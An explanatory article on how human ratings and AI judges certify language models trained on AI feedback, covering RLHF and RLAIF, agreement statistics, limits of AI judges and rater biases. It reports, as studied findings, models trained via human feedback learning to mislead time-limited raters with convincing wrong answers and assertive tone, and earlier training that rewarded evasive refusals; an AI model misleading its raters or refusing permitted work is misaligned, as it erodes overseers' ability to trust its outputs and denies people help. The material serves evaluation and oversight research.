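# Human evaluation of AI models that outperform their raters

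## How do human ratings certify a method trained on AI feedback?

In human evaluation of AI models, people judge what a model produces. They may be asked which of two answers is better, whether a summary is accurate, or whether a reply could do harm. Developers train models on these judgements and also offer them as evidence that a finished model, or a new way of training one, works. A rater is anyone who makes these judgements, such as a crowd worker who picks the better of two summaries or a physician who grades medical advice.

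Since about 2022, developers have replaced much of the human rating used in training with AI feedback. A model compares or scores outputs, and another model, or the same one, learns from the result. People still do most of the evaluation of the trained models, at least for the main claim. A method that uses AI feedback counts as a success if human raters like its outputs as much as those of a method that uses human feedback. This test is only as reliable as the raters' ability to tell a good output from a bad one, which there was little reason to doubt in the early studies.

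### Human labels and AI labels

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. It starts from a language model that has learned to predict text. In the first stage, developers fine-tune this model on examples of good answers, which gives them a supervised baseline. In the second, they draw two answers to the same prompt and ask a rater which is better. The rater's choice is a preference label, and a typical project collects tens of thousands of them. Developers then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, so that its scores reproduce the labels. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, training minimises the average of

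−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where y₁ is the answer the rater preferred, y₂ is the one the rater rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of zero amounts to predicting a coin flip. A gap of two amounts to predicting an 88% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Many versions subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts far from the supervised baseline. Without this penalty, the policy may produce text that the reward model scores highly but people find unnatural or poor.

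Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) changes the source of the labels in the second stage and can leave the rest unchanged. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two methods at Google. Their labeller was an off-the-shelf language model. It received a text and two candidate answers, wrote out reasoning about their quality, and was then prompted to answer "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues used the probabilities of those two completions as the label, so a label could be 60 to 40 instead of all or nothing. They gave the labeller every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order affected its choices. On summaries, the largest labeller favoured the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest in 56%. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

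*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with a model's estimate. The important questions are how well the estimate matches human judgement and how its bias affects the learning that follows. Newer methods often have the model score an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, instead of choosing between answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces this approach to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of applying one fixed list of principles to every prompt. Many of its successors generate a separate rubric for each prompt and add up weighted scores for the criteria.

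### Checking the labels

People can certify a method trained on AI feedback by checking the AI's labels against human labels, which doesn't require a trained policy, or by comparing the finished models.

Checking the AI's labels requires a reference label, the answer that researchers treat as true when they score a rater or a model. Here, the reference label is a human rater's choice. If the rater preferred the first summary and the AI labeller chose the second, researchers mark the AI labeller wrong, whether or not the first summary was really better. The best of the eleven prompt designs that Lee and colleagues tried matched human preferences on 78.0% of summary pairs.

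That figure is not directly comparable with the inter-rater agreement for the same dataset (how often raters give the same judgement on the same item), which earlier work had estimated at 73–77%. The earlier estimate covers the dataset at large, while for summaries Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the human rater had been highly confident. Pairs that people find easy are presumably easier for a model too, which would make the model's agreement look stronger by comparison. For dialogue, where no such filter applied, the best prompts reached 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness.

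Raw agreement has another weakness. Suppose two raters each favour model A in 80% of pairs, and do so at random. They will agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) without having read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect by chance. If the two raters in fact agree on 84% of pairs, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

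Correcting for chance agreement can matter a good deal. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, then asked human experts and AI judges to compare its plans with those of the original model. An AI judge is a model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person. Here, GPT-5-Thinking read two plans and named the better one. It matched the experts' majority 75.3% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9%, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.44 and 0.27. The experts mostly preferred the trained model, and Gemini preferred it more often than GPT-5-Thinking did (80% against 62% on the full test set), so chance accounts for more of Gemini's agreement. The sample was small, though, and each kappa has an uncertainty of roughly 0.2.

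In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested how well language models could pick the better of two assistant replies. They wrote 438 pairs of replies and used their own judgment of which was better as the reference label. When the largest models reasoned step by step, they were almost as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Good agreement with human preferences does not guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models, each on AI labels from a different prompt. The one that better predicted held-out human preferences, at 77.9% against 74.2%, produced the worse policy. They concluded that the way to test a reward model's usefulness is to train a policy with it and have people judge the result.

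### Comparing the finished models

The usual measure for that last step is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's output to another's. If raters prefer model A's answer to model B's in 60 of 100 comparisons, A's win rate against B is 60%.

For their comparison, Lee and colleagues trained the smallest version of PaLM 2, a now outdated Google model family from 2023, on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For the first two tasks, raters ranked several answers to each prompt from best to worst, without ties. For harmless dialogue, they instead marked each answer as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe and therefore difficult to rank. Three raters judged each of the roughly 2,000 items across the tasks.

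| Task and measure | As rated | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback against supervised baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback against supervised baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback against supervised baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback against supervised baseline | 64% | 61% |
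| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback against human feedback | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless dialogue: share rated harmless, AI feedback | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless dialogue: share rated harmless, human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless dialogue: share rated harmless, supervised baseline | 64% | 64% |

On the first two tasks, raters showed no significant preference between the methods, with head-to-head win rates of 50% and 52%. On the third task, AI feedback did better. In a further variant, the model that gave the feedback and the model that learned from it started from the same checkpoint, and raters still preferred the trained model to the baseline in 66% of helpful dialogues. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still refers to initial studies in which AI feedback does about as well as human feedback, or better.

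The right-hand column of the table adjusts for length, because both trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 and 161 characters against 132, and length can sway raters. Lee and colleagues used a statistical model of how raters' choices depended on relative length to predict the win rate for answers of equal length. On summaries, this removed more than half of the margin over an even split. The adjustment may overcorrect, since a longer summary can also be a better one, and Lee and colleagues call it imperfect. AI and human feedback still perform about equally after the adjustment, because those two models wrote at nearly the same length, but there is less evidence that either model improved much on the baseline.

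The rule against ties also pulls win rates towards 50%, because raters who see no difference must still choose. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) allowed ties. The majority of human raters favoured the trained model in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%, and the remaining 40.6% were ties. Counting each tie as half a win would raise the trained model's win rate to 71%, and excluding ties would raise it to 85%. Win rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies treat ties the same way.

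Researchers comparing more than two models often convert win rates into Elo scores, a scale borrowed from chess on which only differences have meaning. A difference in Elo gives an expected win probability, and *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) uses this interpretation. On the usual scale, a model that is d points ahead of another should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, so a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

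Bai and colleagues certified Constitutional AI with Elo scores based on crowd workers' choices between models. In their method, a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers in line with written principles, and learns from the rewritten versions. A model then labels pairs of answers by choosing the one that better fits a principle drawn from a list of sixteen. The 182,831 labels for harmlessness came from AI, but the 135,296 for helpfulness still came from people. Crowd workers then held conversations in which two models answered each turn, and chose between the answers. The Elo scores rest on 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots of models taken during training. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI labels were less harmful than those trained on human labels alone.

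In Anthropic's earlier work, crowd workers chose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless. The model trained on human harmlessness labels had learned from the old instructions but was rated under the new ones. Bai and colleagues say this change likely lowered its score. Some of the advantage of AI feedback in this comparison may therefore come from the new instructions, and the study gives no way to tell how much.

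Elo scores can also come out almost level. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, drew up a constitution from statements that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. They trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution, and kept everything else the same. Raters made 500 comparisons for each pair of models. On helpfulness the public's model scored 6 and the standard one 8, which is not a significant difference and corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.3%. On harmlessness the scores were 0 and 22, only just significant, or about 53%. (The text calls this second score harmlessness and the table calls it harmfulness, so even the direction of the small gap depends on which label is right.)

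With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a single pairing of that size cannot reliably detect a gap this small. The two models behaved differently despite the near tie in overall preference. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of an automated test, and it was more willing to answer questions such as whether the moon landing was faked.

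### How developers certify current methods

By 2026, people typically evaluate models later in development and less often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to compute win rates with an AI judge on at least 500 prompts and to save human evaluation for the final choice of model, because human evaluation is too slow and expensive to use during training. Some win rates involve no people, as in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), where a simulator of human choices supplies both the feedback and the win rate.

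The research-plan study by Goel and colleagues is a fairly demanding example of the current pattern. During training, a frozen copy of the original model graded the trained model's plans, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. The only human study came at the end, when 25 machine learning experts compared plans for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes allotted per judgement, or 225 hours in total. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of judgements, and on the goals where all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 to 2. It did less well on practicality, winning only 43.7% of comparisons on how clear a plan was to carry out and 36.4% on feasibility.

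An AI judge, Claude-4-Sonnet, had guided development up to that point, including the decision on when to stop training. It matched the experts' majority overall preference 50% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08. During development the judge had scored plans against rubrics instead, but its kappa with the experts on single rubric items was not much higher, at 0.13 to 0.16. The trained model still won the human comparison, so the judge's scores were apparently good enough on average, but nobody would have known that without the human study. There was no such study for the medical plans or for those drawn from preprints in other sciences, so the evidence for them consists of AI judges' scores. Goel and colleagues add that a developer of a frontier model would also need human experts during development, because no stronger model would exist to act as judge.

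OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 had a broader human check. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer earns nothing however useful it is. AI graders did most of the evaluation. To validate them, the company had three to five people judge each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour. In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's safety policy. Yuan and colleagues present this as a strength because the ratings then reflect public perceptions of safety. Those perceptions may be wrong,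 however, since a reviewer without technical training may not know whether a detail would help someone do harm.

In other work, people validate an AI judge, which then evaluates the model. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) presents a method for training models to follow written principles. Its AI judge and 162 crowd workers received the same comparison prompt, and each worker made five comparisons. The human ratings support the claim that the judge can stand in for people, and the judge's verdicts then support the claim that the method works. An error shared by the workers and the judge would go undetected at both steps.

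### Why ordinary raters could judge the early tasks

The tasks in the founding studies suited their raters. A rater can check a 160-character summary against a short Reddit post in a minute or so. Lee and colleagues mention a summary from the model trained on human feedback that gave the author's age as 20, which the post neither stated nor implied. A careful reader could catch that error without special knowledge. In the dialogue tests of Bai and colleagues, the crowd workers wrote the human side of the conversation, so they could tell whether they had received what they asked for. Most adults can also judge whether a reply is insulting or helps with an obvious crime. But Lee and colleagues wrote that trained human experts should be the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

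Many current outputs lie beyond that boundary. An expert needs most of an hour to assess a research plan, and even then is predicting how the work would turn out, because nobody in the study by Goel and colleagues carried out the plans. A long mathematical proof can fail at a single step, and a change to a large program can break something in a file the rater never opens. A rater who cannot find such errors will still choose one output as better, perhaps because it is better written, and that choice counts as much toward the win rate as one from a rater who checked.

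## What does a rating measure when the rater cannot check the answer?

### Taste and correctness

A rating can record a rater's taste or a rater's judgment about a fact. If a developer wants a chatbot whose tone people like, a rater who prefers the warmer of two replies can't be mistaken, because the preference is itself the standard. The main uncertainty is whether the raters resemble the eventual users. But a mathematical proof is valid or invalid whatever the rater thinks of it, so a rating of the proof is a measurement with an error rate, like a medical test.

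Many rating tasks mix matters of taste with matters of fact. A rater who picks the better of two summaries is judging both how pleasant each is to read and how accurate it is, and the choice alone doesn't show how much each counted. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates correctness from human approval. A panel of experts with unlimited time would typically establish correctness, but in practice developers collect approval, usually from individual raters with a time limit. On questions of fact, developers want correctness, but approval is often all they can practically measure.

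### Checking versus producing

Raters may still be able to judge a model that outperforms them, because people can often check an answer that they could not have produced. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* uses the more familiar example of Sudoku, as well as a large website that a team of engineers may need years to build, though a layperson can quickly see whether it works.

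Preparation can make checking easier still. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem, and a good set of test cases can show whether a program runs correctly without anyone having to read it. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, recommends such tests of "functional correctness" wherever possible. A computer can check, for instance, that a function for computing greatest common divisors returns 5 for 15 and 20. Huyen adds that a whole result is sometimes easier to judge than one of its parts. For example, it is easier to see who won a chess game than to say how good a single move was.

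For other tasks, this advantage shrinks or disappears. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei points out that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Checking also gets harder as the work becomes more advanced. Huyen writes that most people can spot an error in a first grader's arithmetic, but few can spot one in doctoral-level mathematics. A rater can reject a garbled book summary at a glance, but may have to read the book to assess a coherent one.

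*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that the usual examples of checking being easier than solving are misleading because they come from NP, a class of problems that computer scientists define roughly by how easy the solutions are to check. Writing a program that eventually stops is a counterexample. Anyone can write one, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. The writer can choose a simple program, but the checker has to deal with whatever program arrives, just as a rater has to judge whatever the model produces.

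Some of these tasks become more manageable when raters have help finding errors. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that confirming a bug someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it. But confirming one bug does not rule out others, and a rater who approves a program is vouching for all of it.

Wei also proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, models will improve fastest on tasks that a computer can mark. Except on matters of taste, people would then mostly rate the outputs that are hardest to check.

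### What an approval rate measures

Suppose raters accept or reject each output as correct. Their approval rate, the share they accept, depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of outputs that really are correct, t the share of correct outputs that raters accept, and f the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Accepted correct outputs make up p × t of the total. Wrong outputs make up 1 − p of the total, and raters accept a fraction f of them. Adding the two gives

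approval rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

The approval rate is sure to equal p only if the rater never errs, meaning t = 1 and f = 0. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace the equation to 1978 work on disease screening, where using an imperfect test likewise leads to wrong estimates of how common an illness is.

If raters accept 90% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, a model that is correct 70% of the time gets an approval rate of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. A model that is correct 80% of the time gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. Both scores look plausible, but a ten-point difference in accuracy has become a five-point difference in approval.

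This follows from rewriting the equation as f + p × (t − f). If t and f are the same for both models, subtracting one score from the other cancels the first f, so the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by t − f, which is 0.5 here. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives this result for AI judges and calls t − f by its statistical name, Youden's J. If raters accept right and wrong outputs equally often, J is zero and the approval rate carries no information about p.

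A smaller gap also takes more ratings to detect. The number needed is roughly proportional to the sum of the two scores' variances divided by the square of the gap. With perfect raters, a study would need about 290 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between scores of 70% and 80% at the usual 5% significance level. With the fallible raters, it would need about 1,090, nearly four times as many.

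In that example, extra ratings can make up for the raters' errors. They cannot do so if one model's errors are more convincing than the other's. Suppose raters accept 65% of the weaker model's wrong outputs and still 40% of the stronger model's:

| Model | Correct outputs | False approval rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 70% | 40% | 75% |
| Stronger model | 80% | 40% | 80% |
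| Weaker model with more convincing errors | 70% | 65% | 82.5% |

The weaker model now ranks higher, and a larger study would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain. In this example, the ranking reverses once raters approve more than about 57% of the weaker model's wrong answers. Such rates are realistic, since time-limited raters in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted 41% to 70% of wrong answers to reading questions, depending on how the model had been trained.

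Fiedler documents a case in which AI judges, used in place of human raters, reversed the ranking of two small models. The models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. One judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the confidence interval for that difference excluded zero. A second judge also ranked Qwen higher.

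The main cause was a difference in t. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and 74.6% of Gemma's, but accepted their wrong answers at fairly similar rates. A model can therefore lose a comparison because its correct answers are less convincing, even if the rater accepts its wrong answers about as often as its rival's.

If researchers know t and f, they can solve the equation for p, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI judges. With human raters, they would first need outputs whose correctness they had established another way.

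### What a 50% win rate can mean

Fiedler notes that the approval equation also applies to win rates. A simple version assumes that raters see which output is better in a share d of pairs and choose at random in the rest. If model A's output really is better in a share w of pairs, its expected win rate is

d × w + (1 − d) × 0.5

Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B in 80% of pairs. If raters always see which answer is better, A's win rate is 80%. If they see it in only one pair in ten and guess on the rest, A's win rate falls to 53%, and if they guess on every pair, it falls to 50%. A win rate of 50% may therefore mean that the models are equally good or that the raters cannot tell them apart.

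When raters show no preference between a model trained with AI feedback and one trained with human feedback, the models may be equally good, or the raters may have missed the differences. In the summary comparison by Lee and colleagues, raters preferred both trained models to the supervised baseline, which is some evidence that they could judge quality, though they preferred them partly because their summaries were longer. Including a model known to be worse is a sensible control, but it tests only whether raters notice that model's faults, and people who can recognise a clumsy summary may still miss a wrong drug dose in a well-written one.

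Raters' biases can also produce a 50% win rate by cancelling a real difference, for example when model A is more accurate but model B writes the longer answers that raters like. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), pairwise comparisons alone cannot show how much of a preference reflects quality and how much reflects bias, so a statistical adjustment has to assume a split between the two. To estimate the split, researchers need some trusted labels, or they can present the same content in different forms, so that any change in the verdict comes from the presentation. The paper is about AI judges, but the same problem applies to human comparisons.

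### Why agreement cannot certify a judge better than people

If people can't check an output, a more capable model might check it for them. Researchers usually validate an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels, which works while the labels are more reliable than the judge. Once the judge is better than the people who wrote the labels, agreement can be evidence against the judge's accuracy.

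Suppose human labels are right on 75% of a set of yes-or-no questions. A judge that answers every question correctly agrees with only 75% of the labels, while a judge that copies every human error agrees with all of them. Scoring judges by their agreement with human labels therefore ranks the second judge higher, even though it is wrong on a quarter of the questions.

A score between these two is no more reassuring. The people were wrong on 25% of questions, so a judge that agrees with their labels on more than 75% must share some of their mistakes. For example, a judge that agrees on 85% disagrees on only 15%, so it must repeat their error on at least 10% of all questions.

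Developers often compare an AI judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Huyen cites a well-known 2023 result in which GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge can predict what people like, but much weaker evidence that it is correct. Two people who are each right 75% of the time, and whose errors are independent, agree on 62.5% of yes-or-no questions. A perfect judge would agree with them more often than that, and so would a judge that had merely learned the most common human mistakes.

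In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored the same 168 images. Agreement among the people averaged a kappa of 0.531, with partial credit for near misses. The judge's kappa with each person ranged from 0.532 to 0.581. The paper concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable. That seems fair as a claim about consistency, but the agreement scores don't show whether all five raters miss the same flaws.

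*SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) tests how well models assess scientific figures. The best AI system came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while pairs of human raters came that close to each other only 71.5% of the time. These percentages measure different things, because averaging cancels some of the individual raters' errors and makes the average a steadier target than one person's rating. The paper warns against treating its result as evidence that the model checks captions better than people do.

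Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can usually agree with the truth and still rank models incorrectly. If its verdicts are correct on 85% of each model's outputs, each model's score can be up to 15 points too high or too low. Two scores could be off in opposite directions, so without further assumptions only a difference of more than 30 points guarantees the correct ranking. Leading models often differ by a few points, and guaranteeing their ranking would then require agreement above 99% for every model.

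The ranking can even reverse. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by its own answers. Model A gets the same 80% right plus another 5%, for a true accuracy of 85%. Model B gets the same 80% right plus another 10%, for a true accuracy of 90%. The judge marks a model wrong whenever the model is right and the judge is not, so it gives A 95% and B 90%. Among models that are right wherever the judge is right, every improvement lowers the score. Human raters who mark answers against their own mistaken beliefs would produce the same effect.

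In practice, a stronger model can still miss questions that a weaker one gets right. When Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, mark the ten leading models on a multiple-choice test, the resulting ranking was badly out of order but not reversed. In another experiment, they used a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its errors at random, and the ranking was almost entirely correct. Random errors shrink the gaps between models, but errors that depend on which model is being judged can also change their order.

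### How many human labels an AI judge can save

Even a biased judge may be useful if researchers can measure its bias. In prediction-powered inference, an AI judge scores many outputs, and people supply reference labels for a small random sample of them. The researchers compare the judge's scores with the reference labels on the sample and subtract the average difference from the judge's overall score. The result is right on average, however biased the judge is, provided the reference labels are true. Including the judge's scores makes the estimate more precise than it would be with the human labels alone.

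Dorner and colleagues calculated how much precision any such method can add. They express it as the factor by which the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels. With unlimited free judgements, this factor is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's scores. They then proved that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the share of outputs the model gets right. The factor is therefore at most two. If an evaluation would take 1,000 expert labels without an AI judge, it still takes at least 500 with one.

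To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten correct ones, so it has 90% agreement, yet a rejected answer is as likely to be correct as wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels (ρ²) is 0.44, and the judge reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.8. A judge that accepted every answer would also have 90% agreement but would save no labels.

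The proof covers right-or-wrong scores, a human sample drawn uniformly at random, and methods that give the correct result on average. For judges that report a probability, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference but not for every method. The most important assumption is that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model, the limit rises from two to four. When checking an answer is much easier than producing one, a judge can save far more.

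Other ways around the limit have gained less in practice. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models* proposes dividing the outputs into groups and correcting the judge within each one, since a judge that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger in some groups. Dorner and colleagues tried this with the 57 subjects of a multiple-choice test and never found a factor above two when the judge was the weaker model. When a stronger Claude model judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in six subjects. Without grouping, the factor for right-or-wrong verdicts exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

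Later work by Chen and colleagues supports the limit. Using a different branch of statistics, they also found that a tuned form of prediction-powered inference makes the best possible use of right-or-wrong verdicts. In Fiedler's biology example, this method restored the correct order of the two models, but it estimated the gap between them at about 14 points when the true gap was 4.8.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested the savings in human labels with newer models. Each of eight models judged the other seven on MMLU-Pro, which made 56 pairings. The judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairings, compared with having people check a random sample. The largest reduction was by a factor of 1.45, when GPT-5.5 judged the far weaker Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark that includes images, no judge saved any labels.

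One judge in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, assessed about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have quadrupled the number of human labels needed. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. The correction method also contributed to the increase in labels. Choi and colleagues corrected the scores by solving the approval equation, a method that Chen and colleagues had found less efficient than prediction-powered inference. With ideal tuning, prediction-powered inference never needs more labels than an evaluation without a judge.

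Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to any imperfect evaluator, including poorly instructed crowd workers. If the crowd's majority verdict is less accurate than the model, even unlimited crowd ratings can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

Choi and colleagues took the true labels from the benchmark's answer key, but research plans and medical advice rarely have one. If the raters from the worked example, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.4, supply the reference labels for a model that is correct 90% of the time, they will approve 85% of its outputs. A perfect AI judge would report the true figure of 90%, but prediction-powered inference would treat the five-point difference as the judge's bias and lower the score to 85%.

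## Do raters mistake fluent and confident writing for correct answers?

A rater who cannot check an answer has to judge it mostly by how it reads. Good answers tend to be fluent, confident, detailed and clearly laid out, and they usually fit what a well-informed rater already believes. These cues are fairly useful with human authors, because people who know a subject usually write about it more easily than people who don't, but a language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one.

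Fluency has lost most of its value as a cue. In 2021, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues found that untrained readers did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's stories, news articles and recipes from human ones. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had crowd workers check 900 texts, most of them written by four language models and the rest by people. The workers found grammar or spelling mistakes in about 1% of the texts. They gave the human-written texts an average quality score of 3.62 out of 5, in the middle of the models' range of 3.49 to 3.79.

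### Anchoring and the taste for good writing

Raters may favour good writing simply because they like it, which need not affect what they believe about the facts. Someone can prefer the better written of two essays and still notice that it gives the wrong date for a battle. Anchoring, the tendency of an early impression or figure to pull later judgements towards it, does affect belief. An anchored rater who finds the opening of the essay authoritative expects the rest to be right, and is more likely to miss the wrong date.

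Hosking and colleagues separated judgments of fact from judgments of overall quality. One group of crowd workers gave each text an overall score, and another marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

The workers also saw decoys, which were texts a model had written for a different prompt. The decoys were irrelevant but no less true than the other texts. The workers were told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but they reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the decoys. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers quickly formed a low opinion of the decoys and then expected mistakes. Carelessness probably does not explain the result, because the workers rated the decoy below the text beside it more than 97% of the time.

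### How an assertive tone hides errors

Anchoring should also work in an answer's favour, and Hosking and colleagues tested this by varying the tone. They put a hidden instruction before each prompt, telling the model to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Other versions asked for simple words, as if for a child, or for complex and technical language. Across these versions and a plain one, five models wrote a total of 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

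Separate groups of crowd workers rated the quality of these texts, marked their errors, and judged how assertive and complex they were. All the workers were native English speakers with perfect approval records on the recruitment platform. Hosking and colleagues instructed those marking errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then carefully annotated 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer.

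| Tone of the text | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by careful annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Plain | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers reported errors about a fifth as often as careful annotation did in plain texts, and less than a tenth as often in assertive texts. Of the three tones, they found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, which had the most. The same happened with inconsistency, meaning that a text misrepresents the material in the request. Crowd workers found it in 2.6% of assertive texts, while careful annotation found it in 19.3%.

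Complex language did not mislead the workers about facts in this way. They reported similar error rates for simple and complex texts, and the complex ones did seem to contain somewhat fewer errors.

The careful annotation covered only about 60 texts for each tone, so each of its rates could be off by roughly ten percentage points. The annotators also knew what they were testing. The instructions changed more than the tone, because cautious texts also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowd workers' 22-point shortfall on assertive texts is too large for sampling error to explain, but it is less certain how much of it comes from tone.

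Other early studies had similar results. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave raters deliberately flawed answers, and the raters scored answers with factual errors higher than ones that were too short or ungrammatical. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people were less confident in a model's answer when its explanation included "I am not sure" than when it sounded certain. According to *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using retrieved passages or model explanations were overconfident when they judged wrongly.

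The models in these studies are outdated, and current ones make fewer mistakes on such simple tasks, but readers have probably changed less. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions alone and then saw a model's answer with its stated confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their confidence rose twice as much, from 69% to 85%.

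### Length and layout

The crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues also preferred longer texts, until the texts became repetitive. Votes on recent models show a similar preference. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained their own version of the same base model. Visitors to a research conference and a website then compared answers from two anonymous models at a time. In the 999 comparisons where the answers differed in length and the voter picked a winner, the longer answer won 72% of the time. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

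Some of that preference was surely reasonable. The lowest-rated model's answers were under 150 characters 21% of the time, which is too short for many questions. The voters were also attentive, passing 100 of 102 checks in which one answer was off-topic.

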